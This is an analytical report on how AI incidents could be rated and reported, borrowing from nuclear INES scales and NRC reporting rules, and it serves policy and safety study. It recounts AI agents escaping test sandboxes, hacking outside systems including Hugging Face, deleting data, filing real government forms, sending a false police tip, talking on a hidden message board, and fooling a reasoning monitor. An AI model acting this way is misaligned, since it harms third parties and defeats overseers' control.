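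Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes two cases that are hard to classify. Both involve models that Anthropic was testing, and the company disclosed them in October 2026. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. The practice page failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications, in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Staff may have lost time on them, but that hardly amounts to harm to property or a community. The case is a hazard only if such applications could plausibly have hurt somebody, for example by leaving a false record under a real person's name. Careful raters could therefore disagree about whether it was an incident, a hazard or neither.

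In the other case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. If officers had detained an innocent person because of the tip, the case would have been an AI incident. If they had filed the tip and done nothing, it would have been a hazard at most. The classification therefore depends on what the police did in the more than two months before Anthropic knew about the tip.

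The US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA have since offered a definition that does not depend on harm. Their voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator has set. The event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident. The visa applications fit the definition of a control incident well, since the model left the practice environment for a live government service. However, raters must decide which actions are "significant". The agencies leave a common scoring method to future work and advise each developer to set its own severity scores.

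### The MIT tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports that volunteers and experts submit. Its current scale, described in the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, covers 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the types come from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They include physical harm, financial loss, loss of privacy and harm to democratic norms. The tracker's staff added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation.

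A language model assigns the scores. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method as it worked when the tracker covered only the original ten types. The software sent the reports of an incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which summarised them and listed the harms by type. In a second request, the software gave the model only that list and asked it to rate each harm. Mylius separated the two steps because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. The software also stored a short justification for every decision, so a person could trace the source of a bad rating.

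In 2025, spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20 per cent of incidents, and by more in a few. Differences were more common for harms that are hard to quantify. Two points is a large difference on a five-point scale. The tracker now reports that the model agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article presenting this result has not yet been published. How good the result is depends on how closely the experts agree. The article should also report agreement separately for harms that occurred and harms that did not. Most incidents cause only a few of the 13 types of harm, and a model can easily match an expert on harms that clearly did not occur, such as environmental damage from a chatbot's bad legal advice.

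Even accurate ratings would have limited statistical use. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analysed the tracker's data from June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents and rated direct, indirect and inferred harm separately. The paper treats the levels only as ranks, because nothing shows that the gap between 2 and 3 equals the gap between 3 and 4. An average severity of 2.5 would therefore mean very little. Each INES level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below it, though the cost data of Wheatley and colleagues did not fit this pattern.

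The tracker also differs from INES in that it puts an event with no reported harm at the lowest level, however close the event came to a disaster. It would rate the Forsmark voltage surge, a Level 2 event on INES, as negligible.

### Other proposals

There seems to be no AI scale modelled directly on INES, but several proposals from 2025 and 2026 borrow from nuclear or other engineering practice. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) takes up a method that nuclear engineers use to estimate the chances of an accident. It has six levels of harm, with examples for each type. Small trade sanctions after a diplomatic disagreement are at the lowest level, together with the loss of 1,000 acres of old-growth forest. Nuclear war between major powers is at the highest. A formula based on the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, sets the size of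 the levels:

size of level n = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7)

Since F(8) is 21 and F(9) is 34, Level 1 has a size of 21 and Level 2 has a size of 21 × 34 = 714. Level 3 is 55 times the size of Level 2, and Level 6 is 233 times the size of Level 5. The growing steps are meant to reflect how the effects of AI can cascade through society. But the formula's starting point and range were chosen to give practical levels, so the exact factors are a convention and not a finding about how AI harms spread.

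*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sorts events in which people lose control of an AI system into three severity classes and sets out a response for each. For example, the Class 0 response includes closer monitoring and isolation if a system is working against human control. If the loss of control is accidental, Class 0 calls for automatic shutdown devices, which the paper compares to a reactor's emergency shutdown. These classes are closer to nuclear authorities' emergency classifications than to INES because they specify what to do during an emergency.

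An American policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), calls for the government to set hazard levels for AI modeled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and more dangerous models would need stronger safeguards. The scale would rate models before anything had gone wrong, but it could still help in rating incidents, because INES raters also start from the worst accident a site could have, and there is no agreed equivalent for AI models.

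### Testing escalation criteria on real incidents

A rating is useful only if it picks out the events that need attention. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested this with eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They drew the criteria from AI laws and from practice in public health, finance, aviation and other fields.

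A rater works through the criteria in order, first ruling out events that AI did not help cause or that fall in an excluded field, such as military use. The rater immediately escalates three kinds of event, even if nobody has yet been harmed: a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control. For other events, the rater checks whether earlier ones had the same cause and, if so, assesses them as a group. The rater then considers the type of harm and its severity, which must reach Level 4 of 5, followed by spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses. The outcome is "escalate", "alert" (share information) or "discard".

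Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result changed. Five incidents escalated, two led to alerts and three dropped out.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese-linked espionage with Claude Code; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
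| Alert | Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI agent's public attack on a software maintainer |
| Discard | Alleged ricin plot in India, with AI's role unconfirmed; Israeli military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a future school shooter |

These results do not give a miss rate, because the researchers had no independent judgement of which incidents deserved escalation. They also chose the ten incidents to cover different kinds of risk, and the last two in the escalated group draw on the same database entry. Even a random sample of ten would be too small. If the criteria had caught all ten incidents in such a sample, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

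The study is more informative about why criteria miss incidents. Many rules apply only once harm is confirmed, but a developer that sees a model help with a weapon will rarely see what happens afterwards. Rules also tend to assess incidents one at a time. Grok's users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak, and one image might rate a 2 or 3 while all of them together rate a 4 or 5. Other thresholds are hard to apply or leave gaps. The EU's AI Act uses "serious harm to a person's health", which developers have no way to measure, and a Californian threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries would miss a breach that distressed 10,000 people. Finally, some harms, which Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions, have no beginning or end. Their own criteria handle these badly, because a harm that is always present in every country would be escalated either permanently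 or never.

The deepfake and psychological harm cases both escalated at the severity test, which requires Level 4. Yet when the researchers applied the written descriptions of each level, neither case scored above 3 for any single type of harm. The raters seem to have reached Level 4 by judging each group of incidents as a whole, which the written scale does not provide for. The escalations may well have been right, but a rater who followed the scale strictly would not have escalated either case.

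### Two cases from 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, and deleted some records. An internal research model broke into third parties' accounts but stopped when it recognised that the accounts were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken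 into outside systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August.

Few protections were in place. The tests were not isolated from the internet, and Anthropic had left out the safeguards that come with its released models, as is normal in tests of hacking ability. The company discovered the incidents later, by searching transcripts. The attacks were limited to some extent because each involved a single model that kept to its exercise, and the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. The only other protections were the security of outside systems and the models' own restraint.

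The second case was larger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in cybersecurity tests in July left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also gained full administrator access to a computer cluster inside OpenAI. The events did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

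OpenAI had several warnings. According to its technical report, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alarm led responders to the test, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July another alarm prompted OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the runs, and a day later it connected them to the intrusion. The protections that eventually worked were the alarm, the staff's ability to halt the agents, and Hugging Face's detection and response.

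### An illustrative rating

The three INES criteria can be translated for such cases. The ratings that follow are only an illustration, with no official standing.

In an AI scale, the INES criterion of effects on people and the environment would become harm outside the developer. Modelled on the INES levels for doses, injuries and deaths, the scale could rate unlawful access to other people's systems or data at 2, lasting damage at 3 and a death at 4. Both cases would be rated 2, but Anthropic's would rise to 3 if the owner of the deleted records could not restore them.

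For AI, the equivalent of damage to barriers and controls inside a plant is loss of control inside the developer. The counterpart of a melted core might be a model taking over the systems on which its developer trains and stores models. That would be a 5 even if nothing got out of the company. OpenAI's agents controlled one research cluster, which is serious but much less severe, so a 3 seems fair. Anthropic's incidents get a 0 because the damage was outside the company.

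To rate defence in depth, raters need to know the worst possible accident and how many independent safety layers remained. Under INES, a layer may fail at most about once in a hundred demands, and a model's restraint is far less reliable than that. When Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. The time limit on a run might count as a layer at Anthropic, though 34 hours is long enough to do harm. At OpenAI, the alarm and the staff's ability to stop the runs count as one layer, because neither is useful without the other. Hugging Face's security does not count, because a developer cannot rely on its victims' defences. Each case therefore has at most one layer.

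| Criterion | Claude models in outside systems | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Harm outside the developer | 2 | 2 |
| Loss of control inside the developer | 0 | 3 |
| Defence in depth, if the worst accident is Level 3–4 | 2 | 2 |
| Defence in depth, if the worst accident is Level 5–7 | 3 | 3 |
| Illustrative rating | 2 or 3 | 3 |

The rating of Anthropic's case depends on the worst accident that raters consider possible. For a reactor, they can work this out from the amount of radioactive material in the core. Nobody can do the same for an AI agent with internet access, and informed people disagree widely. *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over* (Tidy, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of an independent report on the OpenAI incident, who felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Anthropic called its own incidents serious but found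 no new kind of misbehaviour in them. An INES rating would hide much of this disagreement, because the scale caps near misses at 3. Someone who shares Cotra's view would find a 3 far too low for the OpenAI case.

The facts behind a rating can change too. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the events as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they took them for part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after finding that making the surroundings look more real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did unless the model had unambiguous proof that they were real. A rater in July might have counted the model's restraint as an intact layer of defence that an error had bypassed. The September findings would have ruled that out, and a provisional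 rating could be revised to reflect them.

Outside experts may also see only part of an event. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis of 7 to 13 July only. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the alarm of 27 June or the takeover of the research cluster on 19 July. The alarm matters to the rating because it concerns a layer that failed, and the takeover because it accounts for the 3 under loss of control.

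### Harms without a common unit

INES can convert releases of different radioactive substances into one unit, iodine-131 equivalent, because they all harm people through radiation. The AI scales use the same numbered levels for harms that share no mechanism, such as a stolen password, a racist hiring decision and a fatal car crash. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a scale adapted from CSET's taxonomy and the MIT tracker. Level 5 on that scale includes more than a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion or more, and a total surveillance state.

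These thresholds for deaths and financial loss are inconsistent. Wheatley and colleagues valued a death at $6 million in their study of nuclear accidents. At that value, a million deaths would cost $6 trillion, 60 times the $100 billion financial loss that qualifies for the same level. Mylius avoids this contradiction by not claiming that a 3 for privacy equals a 3 for physical harm, but then the highest number across the types of harm has no clear meaning either.

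Money could serve as a common unit, as it does for insurers and courts. It works well enough for stolen funds and damaged property but badly for rights, because a price for unlawful surveillance would depend almost entirely on who set it. Gomez and colleagues accept that any shared scale involves such value judgements, and they warn that easily counted harms tend to get more attention.

It is probably best to keep a separate scale for each type of harm and publish the type with the number, as in "privacy 3". Readers could then compare one privacy breach with another and would not mistake it for a crash with injuries. Separate scales would also address Smythe's complaint that one INES level covers quite different kinds of event. Some fields already have their own scales. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which studied self-driving car incidents, recommends established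 measures such as KABCO. American police use KABCO to grade crashes from property damage only, through three degrees of injury, to death.

Separate scales make it easy to underrate an event that causes moderate harm of many types, as the deepfakes did. Raters could add one level when several types reach the same number, much as INES adds a level for faults that a count of failed equipment misses. This system would be more complicated than INES, whose main advantage is that it gives a single number. Officials would have to explain ratings such as "privacy 3, financial 2, physical 0" on television.

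### Layers that share a weakness

It was hard to find even one independent layer in either case, in large part because both companies ran the tests without the safeguards of their released products. They wanted to measure their models' full capabilities, but this one choice removed several protections at once. Anthropic later calculated that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. Each of these safeguards might count as a layer in a released product, but not in a test run without them.

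Layers can also fail together while they are switched on. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or reckless behaviour. The monitors would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model's reasoning included an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor also accepted it. A rater who listed the model's judgement and the monitor as two layers would have counted the same fault twice.

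A shared cause of failure can weaken AI safeguards as it does emergency pumps, and the effect can be larger. If a model misbehaves in one run in 100 and an independent monitor misses one bad run in 100, harm gets through once in 10,000 runs. If the argument that misleads the model also misleads the monitor in half of the bad runs, harm gets through about once in 200 runs, 50 times as often.

Developers can partly address this by measuring a monitor only on runs in which the model misbehaved, since its average performance on ordinary runs does not measure shared weaknesses. They can also combine different kinds of protection, as reactor designers do. Physical disconnection from the internet, for example, does not depend on how convincing a model's reasoning is, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and now calls for several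 independent controls for each security goal.

The remaining difficulty is that AI agents, unlike pumps, may look for ways around safety layers. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit weak points often, and OpenAI warns that agents may attack the controls. A layer's failure rate measured against one model may therefore understate its failure rate against the next. A cautious rater would count a layer only if somebody had recently tested it against a model at least as capable as the one involved in the incident.

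### Small harms to many people

INES raises an event's rating by one level when ten people exceed a dose threshold and by two levels when a hundred do. AI products can affect far more people, each only slightly. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

If the INES rule were extended to add a level for each further factor of ten, a harm rated 1 in a single person would be rated 6 in 500,000 people, the same as the Kyshtym explosion. The figure also does not show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed. Some would have been ill anyway, and any group of several hundred million users will include many people in distress, so a rating based on the total would mostly measure how popular the product was.

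Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the rate, as banks do with fraud. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud every month and investigates when losses rise above a set tolerance. Similarly, a developer could continuously measure signs of psychological harm and report an event if they became more common, for instance after releasing a new model. The change would have a date and a size, so it could be rated like any other event.

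This seems the right approach for such harms, but it needs groundwork. OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping but different things, so their figures cannot be combined. Both have published only occasional studies, while the method requires a continuous record. A product that has harmed people at a steady rate since launch would also never exceed a tolerance based on its own record, so regulators would need an outside comparison, such as the rate of harm among similar people who do not use chatbots.

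### Misuse

An AI scale that left out malicious acts, as INES does, would lose much of its purpose. At least five of the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues examined involved people who used AI, or allegedly used it, to do harm on purpose. Five of the ten incidents escalated, including four of these. The American definition of a control incident also leaves out actions that an attacker directed, for instance by hiding instructions in a text that the model reads. This makes sense for a document about agents that exceed their instructions, but a general severity scale with the same exclusion could rate few cases of espionage, fraud or deepfakes.

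There are reasons to keep deliberate acts separate from accidents. Details of a successful attack can help the next attacker, and the police may want them kept confidential during an investigation. The remedies also differ, since a developer may need to ban a user after a deliberate act and retrain a model after an accident.

None of these reasons prevents raters from rating the damage. Gomez and colleagues considered intent as a criterion and rejected it, partly because raters can rarely establish it at the start. They point to the World Health Organization's rules, under which countries report certain diseases whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. The Hugging Face intrusion looked like an ordinary attack by criminals or a foreign state when the company disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Under the INES rule, the event would have had no rating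 until then, although the damage was the same throughout. An AI scale could rate the consequences at once and record the cause in a separate field that allows "unknown".

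## Reporting incidents and learning from them

An INES rating gives the public a rough idea of how serious an event was, but engineers at other plants need to know which part failed, why nobody noticed sooner and what the operator changed afterwards. Regulators and operators exchange that information through separate reporting systems, most of which are older than INES. These systems also cover many events that would get a 0 on the scale or no rating.

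### What an American plant has to report

In the United States, operators report events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), usually by telephone within hours and then in writing within two months. The rules are in two sections of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* and *Licensee event report system*. The table lists the main triggers for reporting as of July 2026.

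| Deadline | Main triggers |
|---|---|
| 1 hour, by telephone | Declaration of an emergency; a deliberate departure from the plant's operating limits to protect the public |
| 4 hours, by telephone | Automatic shutdown of a running reactor; a shutdown that the operating limits require; a news release about a safety event |
| 8 hours, by telephone | Serious damage to a safety barrier; start of the emergency generators; a fault that could have disabled a safety function |
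| 60 days, in writing | Most of the technical events above; operation outside the limits; a single cause that disables several backups |

Most of these triggers are physical facts that staff can establish within minutes, such as whether a generator started, and they apply whether or not any harm occurred. In 2024, for example, the Millstone plant in Connecticut had to report that a secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of an accident (Ortega, 2025, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*). An operator generally does not have to report the failure of a single component if a backup in the same system could have done the job.

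The written report has to make sense to an engineer who has never seen the plant. It includes a timeline, the cause of each failure, how the staff discovered the problem, and the make and model of every failed component, which lets other operators check whether they have the same part. It also lists the backup equipment that was still available, similar events at the same plant, and the changes the operator plans.

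The NRC may soon loosen its telephone notification rules. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's lobby group, petitioned the NRC in 2018 to abolish notifications for events short of an emergency, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021). In *Proposed Rule*, Furstenau (2024) asked the commissioners on behalf of the NRC's staff to drop some of the notification triggers. The NRC later merged this proposal into a larger reform. *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), the agency's February schedule, lists 23 November 2026 as the planned publication date for the final rule.

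### From one control room to other plants

On 30 January 2012 an insulator broke in the switchyard of Byron Unit 2 in Illinois. Grid power arrives on three conductors, called phases, and the plant lost one of them. The reactor shut down automatically. Relays should then have disconnected the faulty supply and started the emergency diesel generators. But each safety circuit had two relays measuring the voltage between different pairs of phases, and both had to detect low voltage to trigger the switch. One of those pairs was intact, so the faulty supply stayed connected and several safety motors cut out. After about eight minutes the staff worked out what had happened and disconnected the supply by hand. The generators then started, and the fuel was not damaged.

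The staff declared an Unusual Event, the lowest class of nuclear emergency, so they had an hour to notify the NRC. On 1 March the NRC sent American operators an information notice, which describes a problem but requires no reply. In July it issued a bulletin that required them to explain how their plants would respond to a lost phase. Most plants turned out to have the same weakness. Operators across the country then installed equipment that detects this fault, including at Byron's sister plant, Braidwood.

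The change came late. In 2007, staff at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania took almost four weeks to notice that one of the plant's outside power supplies had lost a phase. The operator filed a written report, but plants such as Byron kept relays that could not detect the fault. A warning from Davis-Besse before the Three Mile Island accident had similarly failed to prompt action at other plants. Reports can prevent further incidents only if someone works out which other plants they apply to and persuades or orders those plants to act.

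INPO does this work for American operators. Its staff screen events for wider lessons and send recommendations to members. WANO does the same worldwide, and both bodies share their reports only with members. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which dates from the early 1980s and mainly serves regulators. A coordinator in each country selects events that may interest others and submits an analysis of their causes. Only the participating organisations can read the full reports, but the two agencies publish an overview every few years.

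Countries are still slow to learn from each other's incidents. In May 2013, sixteen months after the Byron event, Forsmark Unit 3 in Sweden lost two of the three phases of its power supply while it was shut down. Its emergency generators did not start until the staff disconnected the faulty supply by hand.

### Alerting, informing and learning

A call to the NRC alerts the authorities, a press release informs the public, and a technical report on a relay helps other operators learn, though all three may concern the same event.

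An alert has to be quick and can be incomplete. Secrecy matters little, except for the details of a cyberattack. NRC training material gives two reasons for immediate reports: the agency may have to act at once to protect people, or it may need accurate information because the public is worried. The second reason explains why a news release triggers a report.

The NRC informs the public by posting telephone notifications and written reports online. Learning from incidents, however, often requires confidentiality, because the most useful details are about who made a mistake and why. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems combine learning with accountability, meaning penalties or orders to improve. People who expect a fine tend not to volunteer information. In one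 survey the paper cites, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

American aviation deals with this by sending reports to NASA, which cannot punish anyone. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System and removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator may not use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A railway system modelled on it, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 railway companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and already withhold technical details about their models.

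Some evidence for mandatory reporting comes from data breach laws. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Where the law exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key.

Nuclear operators must publish what happened in events above the legal threshold, and they share other experience confidentially through INPO and WANO. The publication requirement is probably easier to enforce than it would be elsewhere, because NRC inspectors work permanently at each plant and would notice an unreported shutdown.

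### What the law requires of AI developers

According to Wei and Heim, as of November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea required incident reporting specifically for general-purpose AI. The Chinese rule concerns illegal content. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act. The next table compares the European and American rules.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Do near misses count? |
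|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, usually 15 otherwise | National authorities | No |
| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Only as background to a serious incident |
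| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer and so raises such a risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Only in the case of deception |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Only in the case of deception |

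The EU's AI Act requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines in days. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused, but the Act still requires Meta to report. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, which concern uses such as recruitment and medical devices, to December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the product. This would matter little for frontier models, because their developers' reporting duty is in a separate article of the Act.

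California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York legislature first passed a broader version of the act, which would have covered the escape of a model's weights or a major failure of safety controls if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the bill largely replaced this definition with California's, so the act leaves out most near misses.

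The intrusion at Hugging Face is a hard case for these rules. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July 2026. If it was a serious cybersecurity breach, the code would have given OpenAI five days from then to report it, although it is debatable whether the code covers an unreleased model. Under California's rules, only the clause on deception could apply, because the intrusion injured no one. OpenAI would have had to decide whether its agents had deceived it and whether this had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A nuclear operator does not have to make judgements like these when a reactor shuts down unexpectedly.

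The deadlines also depend on somebody noticing the incident. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents exchanged ideas on a secret message board throughout May and June, and that staff missed it for weeks. Anthropic did not discover a January break-in until August. The NRC's telephone deadlines for technical events run from the event, which is feasible because instruments monitor a reactor continuously. Under AI laws whose deadlines run from discovery, a developer can report an event months later and still comply, and a developer with poor monitoring has fewer incidents to report. Requiring developers to monitor their models would therefore speed up reporting more than shortening the deadlines would.

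People outside an AI company may notice an incident before the company does. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described incidents found by outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, which documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The four rules in the table require companies that provide AI systems or models to report incidents, though California must also give the public a way to report them.

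These laws are better suited to alerting than to learning from incidents. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only an anonymised summary each year from 2027. None of the four rules sets up a way for a regulator to warn every other company of a specific weakness, as the notice about Byron did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but the agreement is voluntary and covers only members.

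### The OECD's common form

If each jurisdiction collects different facts, nobody can combine the reports. Cybersecurity in the United States is a cautionary example, with at least 45 reporting requirements from 22 federal agencies by Wei and Heim's count. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) offer a standard form for the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They compared four existing databases and classification schemes, found 88 possible questions and kept 29. The form imposes no duty to report and is meant to complement national rules.

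Seven of the 29 questions are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection with the event, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The system's name, its developer's name, the date and the country are optional. This makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, because a victim may not know which model a company used, but it is a poor basis for learning. The form has no question about which safeguards failed and which held, whereas the NRC requires an operator to list both the failed parts and the available backups. Perset and colleagues accept that regulators may want to ask companies with inside knowledge for more information.

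News reports cannot fill that gap. *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, combines events at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot into a single AI-generated summary of a news article. Someone trying to prevent the next escape would need a separate account of what happened at each company and why.

### Ortega's three phases

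Ortega proposes a mandatory American system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. It has three phases, which he models on rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

In the first phase, before release, a developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that its model poses no unacceptable threat. An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. If a developer has claimed that its model can't help a non-expert attack the electricity grid, and then finds a user getting such help, it has to report this even if the attack fails, so near misses count. Ortega considers this clearer than the OECD's definition of a hazard, because staff who are not experts on infrastructure may be unable to judge whether an event could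 "plausibly" lead to harm.

In the second phase, the developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency coordinates the response. American laboratories have the same deadline for reporting the escape of certain engineered organisms. Ortega says the NRC's reporting deadlines range from 1 to 24 hours, but the telephone deadlines for power reactors are at most eight hours.

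In the third phase, learning, the agency can examine the model, its logs and the developer's documents, and it can order all relevant developers to make changes. In Ortega's hypothetical example, an attacker uses a model to write deceptive emails to electricity workers. The agency finds that a new trick got past the software that screens requests, builds a set of tests from it and requires every developer to run them before release. Present laws lack this step, which resembles what the NRC did after Byron, though the agency would have firmer powers.

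Ortega acknowledges that, under this definition, a developer that claims less has less to report. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on a few broad claims. He leaves open how much an event must weaken a claim to meet the definition. A more serious problem in 2026 is that his proposal covers only publicly released models. It would not have covered the intrusion at Hugging Face, which came from an internal test.

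### Several systems instead of one

Wei and Heim list seven choices in designing an incident reporting system: the goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterwards. They do not propose a single design, and they suggest that a government may need several systems, each with one goal.

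Their case studies suggest requiring reports of severe harm, with a short first notice and details later, and making reports of near misses voluntary. They argue that near misses are worth reporting because they are common. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. They also want precise thresholds for reporting. When American rules on car defects were vague, manufacturers denied that problems were related to safety, and one later recalled cars for the fault it had disputed.

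The advice on near misses fits AI less well than it fits hospitals. A nurse who nearly gives the wrong drug may be the only person who knows, so promising confidentiality is the best way to find out. But an AI developer has logs of what its agents did, and a regulator could require it to search them. Voluntary reporting would still help with what isn't in the logs, such as a manager's decision to restart a test after a warning, if staff were willing to speak up.

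### Tens of thousands of events

In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources mentioned models that escaped test environments, hijacked websites and tried to avoid monitors. The number includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and most incidents had caused no known real-world harm.

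Such totals are easy to reach. Mills notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of tests, where escape was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* reports that the NRC expects far fewer responses on its forms for telephone notifications, an estimated 563 a year from all types of licence holder. Twenty thousand AI incidents would equal about 35 years of those responses.

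Whether Ortega's system could handle the number of reports would depend on how developers word their claims. If a developer claimed that its model never tries to escape, every attempt would be an incident, and 20,000 attempts over three months would mean some 220 urgent notifications a day. If it claimed that the model tries in fewer than 2 per cent of runs, it would report only when the rate went above 2 per cent. That would keep the number of reports manageable, but a single disastrous escape could go unreported if the rate stayed below the threshold. A workable case would need both a claim about the rate of attempts and an absolute claim about results, such as that no model has entered an outside system.

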